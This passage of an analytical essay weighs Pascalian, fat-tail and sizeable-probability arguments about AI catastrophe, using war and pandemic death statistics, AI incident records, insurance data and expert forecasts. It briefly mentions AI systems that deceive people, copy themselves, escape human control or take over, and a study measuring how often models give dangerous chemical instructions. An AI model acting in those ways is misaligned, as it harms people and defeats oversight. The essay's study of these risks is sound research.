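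The obvious repair is to consider only dangers that meet a threshold of plausibility. Leben uses one in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, an openly Pascalian case against creating AI. The chemist Otto Rössler claimed in a lawsuit that the Geneva collider might make a black hole and destroy the Earth, and Leben doubts that this claim would meet the threshold. He thinks AI does meet it, and that the risk outweighs any finite benefit because the destruction of humanity would perhaps be an infinite loss. The threshold excludes the stranger, but it treats everything above it alike. If the threshold were one in a million, a danger with a probability of 2 in a million would justify as much sacrifice as one with a probability of 50%.

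Price considers the mugging objection reasonable in general, and says that any practical response has to rely partly on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people have claimed are "very far from tiny". His reply relies on the argument from a sizeable probability, which works only if those claims are credible.

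### When opposite stories cancel

For almost any story in which an action destroys the world, there is another in which the action saves it. Ord and colleagues use this to explain why their method would not forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how a falling pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses from the two choices balance.

Leben uses the same idea to argue against his own case for caution. Humanity might die out because it lacked an advanced AI that could have protected it. If that is also plausible, he says, the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour creating AI. But the losses don't cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Rendall describes the wider problem that if the stakes are infinite, every action has both infinite expected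 value and infinite expected harm, because every action has some chance of leading to either outcome.

With finite stakes, the two probabilities matter again. If creating AI carried a 5% risk of extinction and not creating it carried a 1% risk, creating it would add four percentage points of risk, or 320 million expected deaths. These numbers are illustrative, but people can gather evidence about which risk is larger. For climate change, Rendall considers a story in which cutting emissions causes a depression, then militarist governments, and finally nuclear war. That sequence is possible, but high emissions are much more likely to cause lasting catastrophe.

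Cancellation is a weaker defence against finite but astronomical stakes than it first appears. Rendall adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract visitors from space who might either save the Earth or destroy it. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If they differ by 10⁻³⁰ and the stake is 10⁴⁰ lives, the difference amounts to 10 billion expected lives, so a vague hunch about which outcome is more likely should decide whether anyone may broadcast. If the stake is capped at 8 billion lives, the same difference amounts to less than a billionth of a billionth of a life. The pencil example is therefore harmless only if we have already limited the stake, or if we ignore differences in probability that nobody could detect.

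The table sets these objections against the three arguments.

| Objection | Fat-tail argument | Pascalian argument | Argument from a sizeable probability | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new technology has an unknown tail | Succeeds if ignorance is the only evidence for the tail | Succeeds | Fails | Require a credible way for harm to become global |
| Payment becomes unlimited | Succeeds only if nothing limits the loss | Succeeds if the stake has no limit | Fails, though the amount may be huge | Limit the loss and consider all dangers together |
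| Precautions and benefits have fat tails too | Succeeds until someone compares the tails | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the precaution adds as much risk as it removes | Compare expected losses with and without the precaution |
| Anyone can name a larger stake | Succeeds only if the exponent is 1 or below and there is no cap | Succeeds | Fails | Require evidence for the probability of each size of loss |
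| Opposite stories cancel | Succeeds if nothing favours either story | Infinite stakes give no answer; with astronomical ones, a minute difference decides | Succeeds only if the two risks are about equal | Cap the stake and estimate the difference in probability |

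## Records of past losses: whether a fat tail can be measured

One way to test for a fat tail is to look at past losses and see how quickly the large ones become rare. The result depends most on the largest losses, which are the ones the record has fewest of.

### Estimating a tail exponent

A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest events. The analyst divides the size of each event by the size of the smallest, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and averages the results. The estimated tail exponent is 1 divided by that average. If the five deadliest events killed 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 million people, the average logarithm is 1.39 and the estimated exponent is 0.72. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. Five events give a range from about 0.4 to 1.0, while a hundred would narrow it to within about 10% of the estimate.

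The analyst also has to decide where the tail begins. A high threshold leaves few events to analyze, and a low one includes ordinary events that may not follow a power law.

When the exponent is low, the average of a sample of losses is usually below the true average. In Case A, the power law with exponent 1, half of all samples of 100 disasters have an average below about 6,400 deaths. The true average, with deaths capped at 8 billion, is 16,900. Most of the difference comes from disasters too rare to appear in the sample. In Taleb's example of the "80/20" power law, 92% of observations are smaller than the true average.

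Taleb recommends estimating the exponent first and calculating the average from it. The exponent describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, so the calculation can include events larger than any that have happened yet. With 100 Case A disasters, the estimated exponent would fall between 0.9 and 1.1 about two-thirds of the time, which implies a capped average between 9,000 and 40,000. That range contains the right answer, but it is wide, and the calculation depends on the same power law continuing beyond the largest event on record.

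### Deaths in wars and pandemics

Taleb has applied this approach to wars and pandemics with Pasquale Cirillo, a specialist in applied probability. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. It scales each death toll to the world population of 2015, so the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, which killed perhaps 13 million people, counts as about 390 million deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) does much the same for 72 epidemics, but mainly uses unscaled death tolls.

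| | Wars | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Period | AD 1 to 2015 | 429 BC to 2020 |
| Smallest event in the data | 3,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Start of the tail | 145,000 deaths (scaled) | 200,000 deaths |
| Tail exponent | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average in the tail, from the record | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Average in the tail, from the fitted curve | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

Both exponents are below 1, so the average would be infinite without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb build the cap in by stretching the scale. If *H* is the world's population and *L* is the lower limit of the data, they replace each death toll *y* with

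*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

Most tolls hardly change. If the population *H* is 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and as the toll *y* approaches *H*, the stretched number *z* goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit a curve with a power-law tail to the stretched numbers and then convert the result back into deaths. This gives a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

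The shadow mean for wars depends less on the exact population than on the shape of the curve near the limit. Raising *H* from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the mean only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. By the fitted formula, over half of the 36.9 million comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record (the highest share is 19%, in China's Three Kingdoms period). The formula also gives any war in the tail about a 1 in 1,400 chance of killing more than 99% of humanity. That number follows from the choice of formula, and no historical record could confirm it.

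The evidence for a very heavy tail in the observed range is much better. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the wars in the tail at random, 100,000 times over, and the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) gives an independent check. It fits a power law to 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and finds an exponent of 0.53. (The paper prints 1.53, the exponent for the height of the curve.)

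In the war data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps. Cirillo and Taleb therefore reject the claim that sixty years without one show that such wars have become less likely.

### Corral's criticism

The pandemic estimate is based on only 25 events above the threshold. The range within one standard error of the estimated exponent is 0.47 to 0.91, and Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might raise the estimate above 1.

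Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so the tail eventually falls faster than any power law and the average is finite. When Corral ran artificial samples from such a distribution through the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used, the results looked just like those from the real data.

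The estimated exponent also rises as the threshold for the tail is raised, as it does with log-normal data. If the data follow a power law, the exponent should stay the same, but Corral gets 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. The Hill estimator also cannot detect a thin tail, because it always returns a positive exponent. This last objection is weaker against the 0.62 in the table, which comes from a more flexible curve, though Cirillo and Taleb considered only its fat-tailed versions.

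Corral also criticises the record itself, which contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps by deleting events at random, but this cannot correct a record that is already biased towards the largest events.

Estimates can also err in the other direction. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) warns that samples tend to make tails look thinner than they are. It recommends that if a quantity might follow a power law and has no upper limit, we treat it as a power law with the lowest plausible exponent. This is right far enough out in the tail, but deaths have an upper limit, and the lowest exponent may not matter much below it.

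Corral is right that the data do not establish a power law. But for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics, his log-normal differs little from the best-known power law, Cirillo and Taleb's. If an epidemic has already killed a million people, the chance that it will kill a billion is 1.7% under Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 1.2% under Corral's. Under the power law with exponent 0.34, it is nearly 10%, so two power laws fitted to the same epidemics differ far more from each other than Cirillo and Taleb's does from the log-normal. Corral accepts that log-normal risks can be enormous. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, his curve implied an expected final toll of 109 million, a figure he offered only as a mathematical exercise. Taleb likewise warns against taking comfort from a log-normal with a large spread.

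The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in the data. The second premise of the fat-tail argument, that rare events make up much of the expected loss, therefore holds for pandemics even if the first premise fails on a strict definition.

Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. Suppose each infected person infects *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, outbreaks die out and very large ones are exponentially rare. If *R* is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing. If *R* is exactly 1, the number of deaths follows a power law with exponent 1/2. A large outbreak prompts people to take precautions, which push *R* down towards 1, and this could produce a fat tail. The model is highly simplified, but knowing a possible mechanism helps a lot when the record is too short to show whether the tail is fat.

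### Incident records for AI

AI has no comparable record of losses. The nearest equivalent is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of incidents reported to a public database. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the report.

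High ratings are rare. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. The paper's main index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five positive ratings. Environmental harm has the highest score, 0.461, followed by harm to infrastructure, property and physical safety, and malicious content has the lowest, 0.359.

The high environmental score means that hardly any incident received a serious environmental rating, not that a few disasters cause most of the environmental harm. The index equals 0.462 when every incident has the same rating for all three kinds of severity, and the environmental ratings are nearly all low. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher score does not indicate more severe harm or more people affected. Another index in the same paper, which rises as ratings move up the scale, reverses the order for direct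 harm, with malicious content first and environmental harm last.

No one can calculate a tail exponent from these ratings, because they rank incidents by severity without measuring the amount of harm. Whether extreme incidents dominate the total depends on how much worse each step up the scale is. If a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, the ten worst financial incidents add up to 50 units of harm, against 1,166 for the incidents rated 1. If each step is ten times as bad as the last, the ten worst add up to 100,000 units, against the same 1,166.

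The scale also has little room to distinguish between very severe harms. A 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm, which leaves only one higher rating for everything worse. The ratings are also noisy. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the underlying database often disagree about how severe the same incident was.

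### What insurers know about AI losses

We might expect insurers to have better data, since they have to price losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the industry could insure AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also produced the paper's statistics. Other authors work for the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that AI is dangerous enough for businesses to need cover and safe enough for them to get it, and the insurance firms stand to gain if businesses believe both.

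Its data measure how often things go wrong. An index of incidents, which combines public reports, lawsuits and the two developers' disclosures, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The rate still fell if any one source is left out, and in 35 of the 36 cases where two are left out.

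This is weak evidence that AI became safer to use. There are only three annual figures, and the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies prevented. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by only about 12%, although better detection may have raised the number of actions. The total number of incidents also matters to anyone worried about catastrophe, and the incident index nearly quadrupled.

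Trout and colleagues have only examples to show how large losses are. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false claims in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits may lead to large settlements. But the largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if incidents are no worse than before. If losses follow a power law with exponent 1, four times as many incidents typically produce a largest loss four times as big. We should therefore expect a series of record losses from rising use alone.

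The paper adds that, without more effort to control extreme risks, the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed". This is a conjecture, and the paper fits no distribution to support it. Its appendix says that the falling incident rate is not evidence of how losses are distributed. The conjecture does have a sensible mechanism. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of businesses at once. Corral's model of outbreaks likewise gives a reason to expect a fat tail, but Corral could compare his model with 72 epidemics.

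Better records of losses from AI agents would help only for a while. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so losses from two years ago came from much weaker systems. An insurer of AI agents therefore can't wait a century for more data, as a historian of wars can.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can get around the shortage of data for one part of the problem by running an AI model as many times as they like. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, asked in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* whether a small test can predict failures that appear only after a model has answered far more queries than the test included.

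A model may respond differently each time it receives the same query. For example, a request for instructions to make chlorine gas might fail 999 times and succeed once. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance of success for every query in a test set, take the ten highest values and extend their trend to larger numbers of queries.

The trend follows a power law that describes success rates, not harm. The negative logarithm of the highest success rate shrinks as a power of the number of queries. If it is 8 for the worst of 100 queries and 4 for the worst of 10,000, it should be 2 for the worst of a million. These values correspond to success rates of 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%.

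Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest success rate among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Over the same range, an alternative log-normal method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Unlike Cirillo and Taleb, Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolation, because they had also generated the larger set of queries.

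The forecasts assume that real users send the same kinds of query as the testers. Attackers who learn from their failures would break that assumption, and so would new uses of the model. The results also vary with the test set, since only ten values determine the trend.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would measure how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. That rate cannot exceed 100%, but the resulting harm could range from nothing to a mass poisoning. The method can show how many queries it takes for a rare behaviour to become likely to occur at least once. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the problem, but a million queries will probably reveal it. Like Taleb's point about repeated risks, this supports the argument from a sizeable probability, not the one from fat tails.

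### Outcomes that have never occurred

No AI system has killed or disempowered most of humanity, and we can learn little from the records about how likely that is. If the tracker's 1,498 incidents were independent draws from a single process, the absence of a global catastrophe among them would suggest that the chance per incident is below about 1 in 500. That limit offers almost no reassurance, because although the true chance might be zero, at 1 in 500 the next 1,500 incidents would have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe.

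Extending a curve fitted to small losses gives a definite number for large ones, but it assumes that the same process produces both. This is doubtful even for wars. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. Most of their record therefore comes from a time when wars could not have come close to the limit on deaths. The assumption is even harder to defend for AI. An AI takeover would not come from the same process as a chatbot's mistaken refund, so a curve could describe chatbot errors accurately and still miss the risk of takeover. A catastrophe with a separate cause would look like Case C, whatever the shape of the tail for smaller losses.

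Some researchers instead ask experts to estimate a whole severity distribution, but this records judgements rather than losses. Incident data and tests are more useful for studying the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as how often models act against instructions, how often safeguards fail and how far one fault spreads. Researchers can measure these now, and the results bear on the baseline risk more directly than any estimate of a tail exponent.

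## Expert estimates: how large the stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are

There is no record of losses from AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability rely on people's opinions. These estimates range from about 20% down to 1 in 30 million, partly because they cover different outcomes. Researchers have used "catastrophe" to mean a loss of $100 billion or the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and "existential catastrophe" to mean outcomes as bad as extinction. We can infer little about the probability of one of these outcomes from an estimate for another.

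### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

The most detailed recent exercise is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

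The list of 24 risks includes fraud, job losses and environmental damage, as well as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected by September 2030.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
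| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The full scale has eight more columns, for harms such as lost privacy and the collapse of democracy. An outcome could count as catastrophic under any of them.

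Experts gave probabilities for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
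| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, hack or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

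These probabilities are high for a five-year period, but the financial threshold is not far above losses that already occur. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five more years at that level would total over $100 billion, so an expert who counted cumulative losses could predict a "catastrophe" without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already exceeded that amount.

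The 24 figures also don't give an overall risk, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if the same few catastrophes accounted for every category, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

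The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Only 163 of the 826 people the team invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists may worry most about their own subject. Only 34 panel members declared themselves experts on environmental harm.

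### What the shape of the answers shows

The Delphi answers form a severity distribution based on judgements, not recorded events. For dangerous capabilities, the average score on the five-point scale was 3.49. The panel put most of the probability around moderate harm and 21.5% on disaster (level 5). Without level 5, the average is about 3.1, close to "substantial".

That is enough to support one premise of the fat-tail argument, that extreme outcomes make up a large share of the expected loss. If we read the scale purely in dollars, the top level would account for 73% of the expected loss even if every catastrophe cost only the minimum $100 billion and every other outcome cost the full $10 billion.

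But the scale cannot show whether the tail is fat, because it puts the whole tail in level 5, which includes both a disaster that kills 1.1 million people and one that kills everybody. The table shows four very different possibilities that would each produce the same answer of 21.5%.

| What level 5 consists of | Chance of over 1 billion deaths | Expected deaths from level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial losses only | 0 | 0 |
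| Thin tail: the chance halves with each further million deaths | below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | about 525,000 |
| Power law with exponent 1, capped at 8 billion | about 1 in 4,700 | about 2.1 million |
| A single outcome that kills everyone | 21.5% | 1.7 billion |

The lower levels don't help much in telling a power law from a log-normal, because five levels have only four boundaries and both curves can pass close to four points. The levels are also uneven, with level 4 running from about a hundred deaths to a million and level 3 covering fewer than a hundred.

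Averaging the experts' answers hides more of the distribution's shape. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone chose 21.5%, or from one in which a fifth were nearly certain of catastrophe and the rest gave it almost no chance. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. As with the normal curves in Weitzman's theorem, averaging the forecasts of people who each expect a thin tail can produce a fat one, which would partly reflect disagreement among the experts.

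The Delphi figures are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. If deaths above 1 million followed a power law with exponent 1, a 21.5% chance of exceeding 1 million would imply a 0.027% chance of exceeding 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. Any exponent between about 0.6 and 1.15 would also fit. This shows only that both sets of estimates could be right. The forecasters were different people answering in different years, and nobody knows how much of the 21.5% involves deaths.

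### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, and 89 were experts. The participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds.

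In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. The paper reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

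The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project that tried harder to find out why forecasters disagree, by having 22 people with strongly opposed views work through the question together. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Here too, neither group changed its estimate much.

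The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower numbers without giving a reason to prefer the experts' higher ones. Accuracy on three-year forecasts also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

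The institute put a related question to a newer panel in May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would cause more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

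| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 at 15%. None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance of extinction. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a forecaster could consistently put the chance of this outcome at 10% and the chance of extinction close to zero.

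The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is as well as on the forecasts within it. If these two scenarios were the only possibilities and a forecaster accepted both figures for 2100, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% would raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that over the preceding nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

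The same panel thought a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. They most commonly expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The death toll rises by a factor of 16 million from this question to the one about 10% of humanity, yet the experts' probability for 2050 falls only from 62% to between 1% and 5%. A single power law through those points would have an exponent of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, far below the 0.6 or so that Cirillo and Taleb found for wars and pandemics. This is not a measured fat tail, because the smaller event can qualify through financial damage alone. Forecasters may well also have had separate causes in mind, such as a failed power grid for the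 smaller event and a loss of control over AI for the larger, which would make the slope between the two estimates meaningless.

Someone can accept a purely financial forecast and still think extinction is impossible. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

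Experts gave estimates of several per cent before today's AI systems existed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, was 18%. The two more theoretical groups gave 18% and 24%, and the two more technical ones 6% and 8%. A decade later, the AI Impacts project surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Such estimates have persisted, but that is weak evidence that they are right. The 2012 answers cannot have been based on evidence about modern systems, so they must have come from general arguments about machines more capable than people.

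### Changing the answer format

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, and their answers changed so much with how the question was asked that they give a reason to doubt the numbers. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first listed ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin flip, the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. It then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was lower than the original 2% by a factor of 600,000.

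The follow-up changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. People given a percentage box may write a small whole number when they mean "very unlikely", while people shown a list that includes lightning deaths may write odds of one in millions. The experiment does not show which answer is closer to what people believed. More likely, most of them had no definite number in mind and took one from the way the question was asked. Either way, neither the public's 2% nor its 1 in 30 million is evidence of how large the risk is.

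Experts and superforecasters did not take part in the follow-up. If the new format had lowered the experts' estimates by the same factor, their 3% would have become 1 in 20 million. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on people who already had considered views or regularly worked with probabilities. That is plausible, since tournament medians as low as 0.01% show that some forecasters were willing to go well below 1% in a percentage format. But a much smaller effect would still matter. A factor of 1,000 would turn 3% into 1 in 33,000. The format seems more likely to affect large surveys of AI researchers than the tournament, because many respondents may never have thought about the probability before. Repeating the experiment with experts would be cheap, and we would learn more from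 it than from another survey in the old format.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

Insurers estimate risks from past cases, such as accidents involving similar drivers. The closest past cases to extinction caused by AI are events like animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and forecasters can learn almost nothing from these about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Theory helps with estimating the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates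 differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the experts' estimates for AI extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1%, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot validate these judgements, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions, and the difference in score on those is tiny. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. A whole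 community could therefore inflate tiny risks to 1% without anyone finding out.

They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing too high than too low.

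This objection differs from the charge of Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who count every possible future life, and compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager. But they accept that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy. They attack the probability because the argument from a sizeable probability would work if the probability were sound. They add that governments owe citizens an explanation before restricting their freedom, and cannot base that explanation on a forecaster's hunch.

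Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and so has an interest in the question. According to a summary of the essay, one benefit is accountability, since numbers let others track who predicts AI progress well. This answers part of the objection, because accountability works for questions that resolve often, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting such milestones. But accountability works poorly for a one-off event with a small probability, as their calculation about scoring shows.

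A better reply is that unreliability counts against low estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about the probability of something unprecedented. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it leaves open how large the risk is. Anyone who claims that the risk is below one in a million also has to allow for the chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders.

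### How far off the estimates would have to be

A 5% estimate would have to be too high by a factor of 50,000 for the true probability to be one in a million. The factor is 30,000 for the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction, 3,800 for the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 1,200 for the sceptical group's 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe.

The concerned and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 170. Even if the sceptics were exactly right, the risk would be 1 in 830. Among the results described here, only the answer-format experiment shifted estimates by a factor of more than 50,000, and its participants were members of the public.

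Even strong doubt about the experts can leave the probability well above one in a million. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is only a 1% chance that the 5% estimate is right, and a 99% chance that the true risk is zero. The overall probability is then 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. To get below one in a million, the chance that the estimate is right would have to be under 1 in 50,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the 1% is itself invented, but declining to name a probability gives no grounds for assuming a tiny one.

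The margin is narrower with a stricter threshold such as Buffon's 1 in 10,000, since the sceptical group's 0.12% is only 12 times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, and a twelvefold error is easy to believe. Someone who starts from the lowest estimates and applies Buffon's rule could therefore reasonably set the risk aside. An estimate of 5% would have to be 500 times too high for the true probability to be as low as Buffon's threshold.

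Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would not by itself make the argument Pascalian. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, that chance means 8,000 expected deaths. At Weitzman's $10 million per life, eliminating the risk would be worth $80 billion.

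## What the published cases for AI risk argue

Estimates of several per cent matter only if the people who warn about AI base their arguments on them. We can check by identifying the premise each argument depends on, then capping the loss at 8 billion deaths and ignoring tiny probabilities. The best-known recent warnings depend on a sizeable probability of catastrophe, while an older argument, the one critics usually mean when they mention Pascal, depends on an astronomical number of future lives.

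### Carlsmith's six premises

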